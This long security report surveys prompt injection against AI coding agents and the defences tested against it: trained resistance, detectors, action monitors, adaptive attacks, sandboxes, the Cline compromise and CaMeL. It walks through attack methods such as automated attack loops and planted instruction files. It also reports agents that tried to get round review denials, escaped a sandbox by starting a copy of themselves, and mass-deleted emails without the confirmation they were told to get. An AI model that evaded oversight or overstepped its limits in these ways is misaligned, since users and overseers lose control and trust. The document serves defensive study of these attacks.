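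Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. This shows that the marketplace can deal with known attacks, but not what share of new ones the scanners stop.

Agents themselves perform a few checks, mostly on settings:

| Product | Check | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks whether the user trusts a new folder | Files that change after the user has agreed |
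| Claude Code Action | Restores the project's own settings and main CLAUDE.md before a review | CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, as of April 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Limits which settings the model can change through its settings tool | SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md |
| Hermes Agent | Scans skills before installing them | Skills that an attacker has adapted to pass the scan |

Of these, Claude Code Action comes closest to an integrity check on an instruction file, since it replaces an outsider's version with one the project has accepted. The skill standard does not tie a user's approval to the hash of the version they approved. Li and colleagues want the standard to require this, but note that users would then have to approve a skill again after every update. That may explain why products have been slow to adopt the practice.

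### The model as a delivered file

People who run open-weight models on their own computers also have to trust the model file. Python's pickle format, long used to store model weights, can run code as soon as a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A model usually also comes with a chat template, a short program that combines the system prompt and the conversation into the format the model expects. An attacker who alters the template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights, and the user may never see them. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models. It computes a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs the full list, so a user can detect whether the template has changed since the publisher signed it. As with skills,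 the signature would still be valid if the publisher had added the malicious instructions or trained the model to misbehave.

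## Training and filtering models to resist injected instructions

A stored hash can't help with an email, web page or new project that nobody has approved, so the agent relies largely on a model's judgement. Developers train the agent's model to ignore instructions from outsiders, and add other models to screen what the agent reads or does. The best models of 2026 resist most known attacks, but attackers can adjust an injection until it works, or disguise it as something the user would plausibly want.

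### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks highest, then the user's messages, then text that arrives through tools, such as web pages and files. Using artificial conversations, they trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted.

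OpenAI still tests how well its models resist injected instructions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both indirect injections and direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system prompt or the developer's instructions.

The hierarchy works only if the model can tell where a passage came from. The harness marks the parts of the input, but an attacker can imitate the marks, as HiddenLayer and Unit 42 have demonstrated.

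### Learning from pairs of responses

SecAlign trains a model by comparing two responses to the same input. According to *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each input contains an injection, and one response is secure and the other insecure. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a hotel review that contains an instruction to write a poem. The secure response is the summary, and the insecure one is the poem.

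For an input x, with secure response y_s and insecure response y_i, the model's preference is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

m(x) = log P(y_s | x) − log P(y_i | x)

Training adjusts the model to increase m(x) across all the examples. The model should learn a general preference for the user's task over anything in the data that competes with it, but it may instead learn something narrower, such as what the injections in the training set tend to look like.

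OpenAI tries to avoid this by using GPT-Red, the automated attacker that found the self-replicating injections, to produce new attacks as training continues. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

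### Screening what the agent reads

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the harness blocks the text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined several detectors, each a small language model trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

A detector's threshold is hard to set because injections are rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections but flags 1% of harmless files. In a million files, it would catch 90 of the 100 injections and flag 9,999 harmless files, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Making the detector more sensitive would flag more harmless files, while making it less sensitive would miss more attacks.

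Other detectors run a model on the suspicious text and check whether it behaves as if it had followed an injected instruction. DataSentinel gives a separate model the text together with a dummy task, which is to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contained an instruction that distracted it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, an injection probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

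### Screening what the agent does

A classifier can also examine the agent's next action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Codex's Auto-review uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that screens coding agents' actions before they run.

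A classifier that checks an agent's actions can catch an injection that looks like routine company policy, because the resulting action may still look strange. For example, it can flag an attempt to send a private key to an unknown server without identifying the instruction that caused it. Attacks made of many ordinary steps are harder to detect this way.

The agent also has to accept Auto-review's decisions. OpenAI tested how models behave just after a denial. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts.

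Safeguards of this kind can considerably reduce the success rate of attacks. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without the safeguards and 2.09% with them.

### How many tries an attacker gets

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

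P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an injection works 2% of the time in half of all tasks and never in the rest. The average rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of tasks, and more attempts could never raise this above 50%. Similar injections may also fail for the same reason each time. The formula overestimates the attacker's success because of these effects, but underestimates it when the attacker learns from each failure.

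Published results for Anthropic's models stay below the formula:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Opus 4.6 had no extra safeguards in that test. With them, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

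An attacker who plants one file on a popular website gets one attempt for every agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker would, on average, take over 20 of every 10,000 agents, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### How current models score

The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark uses a fixed set of indirect injections in coding, tool use and screen control. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. OpenAI tested Astra with a different set of Gray Swan's attacks. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded.

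| Model | Anthropic's card, 1 attempt | Anthropic's card, 15 attempts | OpenAI's card, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two cards, so the last two columns aren't comparable. Astra's rate is about two thirds lower than Sol's. If the same were true on Anthropic's set, Astra's rate there would be about 6%, three times that of Opus 5, but the difference may not be the same on that set. Astra's score also reflects OpenAI's safeguards.

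Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen control. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic ran most of these Haiku tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

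OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement from Sol to Astra than Gray Swan's. Indirect attacks by GPT-Red succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop, while the drop on Gray Swan's attacks was about threefold. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red. The internal tests also rank models differently. TechRepublic gives rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other versions of GPT-5.6, which would make both more robust than Sol, but both were less robust than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

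The type of attack matters as much as the model. Single attempts from Gray Swan's fixed set succeeded against Opus 4.8 0.5% of the time, while those by the adaptive attacker in the coding test, which used a different Gray Swan tool, succeeded 7.03% of the time. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

Even a score of zero leaves some uncertainty. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations that browser agents meet, up to 2.8% of such situations could still be vulnerable, and attackers don't choose situations at random. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that injection probes and auto mode together reduced the success rate against Opus 5 to about zero.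 But in August 2026 a researcher published a prompt injection against Opus 5 in auto mode, which appears in Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

Astra also did well when the instructions came from other agents. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged the model to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. This is encouraging for defence against takeover by another AI system, but the messages were fixed, whereas an AgentWorm agent could reply with new arguments.

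Independent evidence is limited. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute helped develop the benchmark in Anthropic's card. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. Government involvement makes the test more credible than one that a developer writes alone. But the scores above come from the developers' own cards, and CAISI doesn't seem to have published separate results.

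### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The main objection to all these defences is that their developers test them against existing attacks, while a real attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to beat it. Nasr and colleagues designed such attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

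In each round of their automated attacks, the attacker wrote several texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model altered the most promising texts. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model against that particular defence. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

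Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
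| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections in text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections in text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

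A fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign by several of the same researchers, was tested on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks on trained models usually imitated instructions from the system, so the models had apparently not learned to tell a real source from a forged one. Injections that got past the detectors often looked like routine office procedures, and a detector can't block these without also blocking many harmless documents.

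The conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, and their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who leaves a file in a stranger's folder gets no such feedback, but many agents are public products, so an attacker can buy the same one and test injections until one works before delivering the file. The contest also suggests that detailed feedback isn't essential. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, who had limited information, collectively succeeded on every one.

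Nasr and colleagues tested neither Opus 5 nor Astra, so their results don't give a success rate for today's agents. They also describe training in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, which has worked better for image-recognition models. Even then, the training protects only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red works this way, and the difference between Astra's internal and Gray Swan results is what one would expect from that limit.

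Detectors are still useful because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks in circulation. But it is a mistake to rely on them against an attacker who has chosen a particular target.

The developers have largely accepted the criticism. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. Some system cards now report results against adaptive attackers and for repeated attempts. This makes the scores more informative but doesn't answer the objection, because someone outside the company may still find an attack that its testers missed.

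### ECLIPSE, an automated attacker for long tasks

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues extended automated attacks to tasks that require many tool calls. Their system, ECLIPSE, plans a harmful series of actions, tests it in a simulated environment, and revises the plan if a step fails. It then writes a natural-sounding request meant to lead the agent through the same steps, and rewrites the tool descriptions so that the sequence looks like a normal workflow. If the agent departs from the plan, ECLIPSE adds a corrective hint to the next tool result.

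The researchers ran 120 malicious tasks on each of seven models, with and without a language model that monitored for attacks:

| Model | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-k3 | 94.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 | 87.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 60.0% |

A simple malicious instruction added to the input never worked on Sonnet 5, yet ECLIPSE succeeded in more than three quarters of tasks.

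These rates don't apply to a delivered file, because the attacker in ECLIPSE is the agent's own user, who writes the request and also controls the tools' descriptions. In the tests with a monitor on DeepSeek, the request alone succeeded 27.5% of the time, and adding the rewritten descriptions raised this to 66.7%. An outsider could control the descriptions by publishing a tool or taking over one that people already use, but would have to rely on whatever the user happened to ask.

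SecAlign cut ECLIPSE's success rate to 0.8%, which seems far better than its successor did against Nasr and colleagues' attacks. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the trained model may have become worse at completing long tasks of any kind, which would lower the attack's success rate without making the agent usefully safer. The other defences they tried left success rates between 43.3% and 85.8%, the lowest with a monitor that examines the whole series of actions. The developers of the tested models don't seem to have published a reply.

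### When the model is supposed to obey the file

Most of this training teaches a model to ignore instructions in material that should contain only information, but an instruction file is meant to contain instructions. If the harness loads a planted AGENTS.md as the project's own, even a model that ranks instructions perfectly by source will give it the project's authority.

The model therefore has to judge whether this user or project would plausibly want such an order. Claude managed this in February 2026, when it refused hackerbot-claw's conspicuous requests. It is much harder when a real project might need the order. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, for example, Opus 4.7 usually obeyed the order to install an outdated package.

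Training against injections may help less here than the scores suggest. If the model mistakes a planted order for the user's own, protection depends on the model's willingness to refuse its user. Opus 5.5 had strong injection results, but Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the same evaluation, which was run without production safeguards. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, according to Help Net Security. Those requests included creating malware, so a model would probably refuse a harmful order even less often if it looked like routine maintenance.

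In 2026, Mozilla's 0din team showed how ordinary an injected instruction can look. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware via 'clean' GitHub* describes a project with a few harmless-looking files and a README with setup instructions. When a user asked Claude Code to set up the project, one step failed with an error. Claude ran the obvious fix, which started a script that fetched malicious commands from outside the project and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The user saw only a message that the environment was ready.

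The user had asked the agent to set up the project, and a person doing that would look for the steps in the README, even though it isn't an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. An agent that refused to follow a README would be of little use to programmers. Each step was also plausible by itself, so neither the source nor the wording gave the model much reason to stop. Tom's Hardware writes that almost every agent is vulnerable to this type of attack, but the demonstration involved only Claude Code and the article gives no success rate.

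The 0din team recommends that agents inspect what a step will actually run before executing it. In Jia and colleagues' tests with poisoned skills, a similar instruction halved the attack success rate on one model. Inspecting only the project's files would help less, since the harmful part of the attack arrived later from outside. Tom's Hardware suggests that very tight limits on a company network's outside connections could have caught the attack, and such limits don't depend on the model finding anything suspicious.

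## Sandboxes and limited permissions

Training and filters depend on a model detecting an attack. A sandbox limits what the agent can do when an injection gets past them, so it has to work whatever the model outputs. An instruction to the agent can't enforce such a limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started mass-deleting her emails anyway. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Nobody had attacked the agent, but the emails would have been safe if its access to the account hadn't included permission to delete.

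### How the operating system enforces the limits

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can block the attempt. When the model issues a command, the harness of Claude Code or Codex can start that command with restrictions. The kernel enforces them on the command and on every program the command starts.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own restricted view of the computer. Codex also uses seccomp, which blocks chosen types of request to the Linux kernel. The defaults below come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

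| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Windows | No sandbox, except inside Windows' Linux subsystem | Its own Windows sandbox |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | Only through a filter, which has no approved addresses at first | Off |
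| Write-protected inside the project | Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, Git's hooks and configuration, code editor settings, command-line startup files | The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |

Claude Code's network filter is a proxy, a small program that runs outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command has no other route to the network. The proxy checks each server's name against the user's list of allowed servers and holds the connection if the name isn't there.

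The sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands, the text commands a programmer would type into a terminal. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. If a component of the ordinary sandbox is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has chosen a setting that makes the program exit.

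Codex needs the user's approval to edit files outside the project or run a command that requires network access. Claude Code needs approval to let a command reach a new server or to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In auto mode, a second model makes both decisions. Codex users can also send eligible requests to a second model, the Auto-review described earlier. It reviews only actions that already need approval, so anything that stays inside the sandbox goes ahead without review. If the reviewing model crashes or runs out of time, Codex does not carry out the action.

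### A hijacked session inside the sandbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a project downloaded from the internet. A text file in the project contains injected instructions, and the model follows them. The attacker wants the user's private SSH key and lasting control of the agent. The user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and left the other settings unchanged, and answers approval requests in person.

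| What the hijacked agent tries | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read the private key | Succeeds unless the user has blocked it | Succeeds unless the user has blocked it |
| Send the key to an unknown server | Waits for the user's approval | Fails without the user's approval |
| Change the agent's settings in the project | Fails | Fails if the settings folder already exists |
| Run a command outside the sandbox | Waits for the user's approval | Waits for the user's approval |
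| Add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Put a back door in the project's code | Succeeds | Succeeds |

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold keys, as the first row shows. This may surprise people who turn on a sandbox to protect their passwords. Users can block particular files in the sandbox settings, but the agent's built-in reading tool can still read them. A "deny" rule in the permission settings blocks both sandboxed commands and the built-in tool. In Codex, a user can set up a profile that makes chosen files unreadable. The example in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks the files in which programmers usually keep a project's passwords.

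Claude Code can also hide a key from a command that needs it. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to approved servers. A hijacked agent could print or copy the placeholder without revealing the key. The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers makes secrets available while the environment installs its software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

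Without such measures, the key's safety depends on the second row. Anthropic warns that file and network limits work only when used together. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to get network access.

If a protected settings file doesn't exist, Claude Code on Linux puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs, so the command can't create it. OpenAI describes the protection of `.codex` and `.agents` only for folders that already exist, which suggests that a hijacked agent might be able to create a missing one.

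The fifth row matters most for a lasting takeover. Neither company's list of protected paths includes the project's main instruction file. A malicious library like NVIDIA's could therefore write an AGENTS.md from inside either sandbox, and the harness would load it at the start of the next session. The sandbox in the AgentWorm trials avoided this by discarding every change, but programmers want to keep the agent's changes to a project. Users can protect CLAUDE.md by adding it to Claude Code's list of files that commands can't change. A read-only entry in a Codex profile could presumably protect AGENTS.md in the same way.

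Codex was also less contained in testing than its documentation suggests. In Forever's Downloads research, it changed its machine-wide settings and escaped the sandbox by starting a second copy of itself. By default, Codex needs approval to edit files outside the project, and a second copy started inside the sandbox would inherit the first copy's limits. Perhaps the tests used looser settings, someone approved a request, or the sandbox had a gap.

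### Keeping the settings out of reach

If an agent can edit its own permissions, a successful injection can remove its limits. In CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, injected text could lead the agent to turn off its approval prompts in a settings file and then run commands without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that the agent could write to project files, including the settings file, without asking. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. At least two other researchers found it independently, which suggests it wasn't very hard to find.

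Write protection would have stopped that attack, but it doesn't help when malicious settings arrive with the project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes vulnerabilities that Check Point found in Claude Code. In CVE-2025-59536, a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, whose commands then ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could make Claude Code send the user's Anthropic access key to an attacker's server, again before the user had agreed.

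Anthropic fixed the first flaw on 22 September 2025 by making tool servers wait for the user's approval, and the second on 28 December by delaying all network traffic until the user has answered the trust question. Both fixes ensure that the user's approval comes first, but much of the protection still depends on that one answer. Weizman's complaint that everyone accepts the trust prompt applies here too.

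Anthropic has since gone further and made Claude Code ignore some settings if they come from a project. For example, a project can't switch off the sandbox's file limits. It can still exempt commands from the sandbox, unless an administrator has blocked this. Until version 2.1.285, a project could also override a user's ban on retrying commands outside the sandbox.

Embrace The Red points out that when someone uses several agents, one agent can rewrite another's configuration, because the files often sit in the same project folder. Neither Codex's nor Claude Code's list of protected folders includes the other agent's settings. A hijacked Codex session could therefore plant a hook for Claude Code to run later, in a folder the user already trusts.

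### Two rules for combining permissions

Blocking one action at a time is slow work, so two short rules have become popular for judging an agent's permissions as a whole. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

An agent with all three can read an injection, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this. The agent in the hijacked session above had the first two, but the network limit stopped it from sending the data out.

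The lethal trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which builds on it, also covers agents that do damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside

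If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

Both rules assume that an attacker can fool the model. They are also easy to apply when someone sets up an agent, since they require only a list of what it can read and do. But that list can be misleading, as the makers of Cline discovered.

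### How the Cline attack got past limited permissions

On 21 December 2025, the developers of the coding agent Cline set up a GitHub job in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Anyone could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions injected into an issue title in every test he ran on a copy of the project.

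According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the sorting job could edit issues but could only read the code. Willison (2026) adds that it had no access to the keys for publishing new releases. But it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. Anyone who could run commands in the sorting job could plant files in the cache, and the publishing job would load those files while it held the keys. The keys for nightly versions also worked for normal releases.

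Khan reported the problem on 1 January and got no answer, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and replaced its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key. A day later, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, somebody used the npm key that Cline had missed to publish a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

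LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may be lower, since automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package twice. A single document could take over an OpenClaw agent, so Rizwan's claim that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk" understates the danger, though a copy that nobody has set up presumably reads no documents.

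The attack probably began through the sorting job, but this is unproven. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies issue 8904 as the malicious one. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he could not tell whether they got in through the sorting job. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the key.

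### What the rules would have caught

In this job, Claude read text from strangers and could communicate externally through its web tools and shell commands. It had access to almost no private data, since the only secret directly within its reach was Cline's Anthropic API key. A reviewer who overlooked that key would have found only two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. The trifecta is also about data theft, while the greater danger here was that an outsider could publish software in Cline's name.

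The Rule of Two fits the case better, but the result depends on whether the reviewer counts the shared cache as a route to the publishing keys. Going by the job's own permissions, the agent had only A and C, and Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows that Meta's original diagram labelled any two properties "Safe". If the reviewer counted the cache, the agent also had B, and a person should have been supervising it. Only a reviewer who knew how GitHub's cache works would have counted it, and Khan describes that part of GitHub as often misunderstood.

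The label "Safe" would be too strong even without a hidden connection, because an agent with A and C can read an injection and then delete files or put a back door in a program without accessing anything private. Meta is more careful in the text of the rule than in the diagram, and promises only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences.

Counting properties one session at a time can also miss an attack if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. An agent might read a stranger's document on Monday and save an instruction from it to its memory file. On Tuesday it might work with private data and send emails, without reading anything from outside. If the reviewer treats the memory file as trustworthy, each session has only two of the three properties, but Tuesday's session combines the attacker's instruction with private data and a way to send it out. The two-property limit works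 only if a file that an outsider may have influenced still counts as untrustworthy input in later sessions. Zha and Wang's defence keeps track of this.

Khan gave Cline more specific advice than either rule. He said the sorting agent should have had no shell and no tools for writing files. The agent at ambient-code was limited in a similar way, by a tool allowlist that backed up the model's refusal. Khan also advised that jobs with publishing keys should load nothing from a shared cache, and that nightly versions should have separate keys that can't publish normal releases. Any one of these measures could have broken the chain he described, no matter how thoroughly the injection had fooled Claude.

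Cline has adopted the first two. It has also stopped using long-lived npm keys, so there is no permanent key to steal. Rizwan compares the original design to giving every GitHub user shell access.

### Harm through permitted channels

A network filter might not have stopped the attack on Cline, because a job that sorts GitHub issues needs access to GitHub. The malicious issue contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from GitHub, according to an account quoted by Krebs on Security.

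Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of an approved address that is too broad. Anyone can open an account there, so an agent allowed to send data to GitHub may be able to send it to an attacker's project. The proxy in Claude Code normally checks only the server's name and can't read encrypted traffic. A program in the sandbox may also be able to disguise a connection's destination. Companies that need more protection can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

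The code an agent writes is another permitted channel out of the sandbox, and network filters can't close it, as NVIDIA's test with internet access off showed. When the user runs that code in an ordinary terminal, it has all the user's access. Anthropic warns that the agent can get out faster if the user exempts a script in the project folder from the sandbox, because the agent can rewrite the script and then run it without limits.

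It is hard to tell whether a skill's sandbox is strict enough. Li and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to declare which files and servers it needs, so neither the user nor a checking program can compare the sandbox's limits with those needs. The same skill may run in isolation on Anthropic's servers but with the user's full access in Claude Code.

### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

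A person usually has to decide whatever a sandbox doesn't settle. Suppose a programmer answers 50 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the programmer will approve harmless requests for about 200 days before a malicious one appears, and by then may no longer be reading them. This approval fatigue is one argument for sandboxes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the sandbox as a way to ask less often, since commands inside it can safely run without approval. OpenAI follows a similar principle in its own use of Codex, letting everyday actions go ahead and stopping riskier ones for review.

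Fewer questions should mean that people read them more carefully, but one careless answer can have a lasting effect. If a Claude Code user approves a server and chooses not to be asked again, the server stays approved in later sessions. A standing permission for a command also lets the agent retry that command outside the sandbox without asking, which the user may not realise. Users can prevent this by forbidding all retries outside the sandbox.

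Auto mode avoids the fatigue by giving the decision to a second model, because its reviews don't get worse after 200 days. But the sandbox was supposed to work even if a model is fooled, and auto mode relies on a model to decide which commands may run outside it.

Isolation also stops some legitimate work. Docker, which many developers use to run programs in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to databases. On a Mac, sandboxed Git can't reach a server over SSH. The usual remedy is to exempt the command, which then runs with the user's full access. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that OpenAI rejected AppContainer, a strong form of isolation on Windows, because it was too rigid for developers who need Git, Python and a shell.

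Neither company's sandbox documentation includes data on how often people approve requests or how many tasks fail because of the limits. There is therefore little evidence on users' patience, and most of it is complaints from OpenClaw users about approving commands.

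## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the agent's plan

A hijacked agent in a sandbox can still misuse whatever its work requires, such as the user's email account. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design meant to prevent hijacking without relying on a model to recognise injections. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads text from outsiders, so that text can't add actions to the plan.

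### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

When the agent fetches an email, the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model can issue instructions to summarise $VAR1 and display the result, but it receives only the variable names. It receives an actual answer only if the controller can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

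Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the user's other files to a stranger. An ordinary agent that reads the notes may obey it. In Willison's design, only the quarantined model reads the notes, and it can't send anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the request about Bob to show a flaw in this design. The hostile text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable holds, so the attacker receives it even though every step is the one the user wanted.

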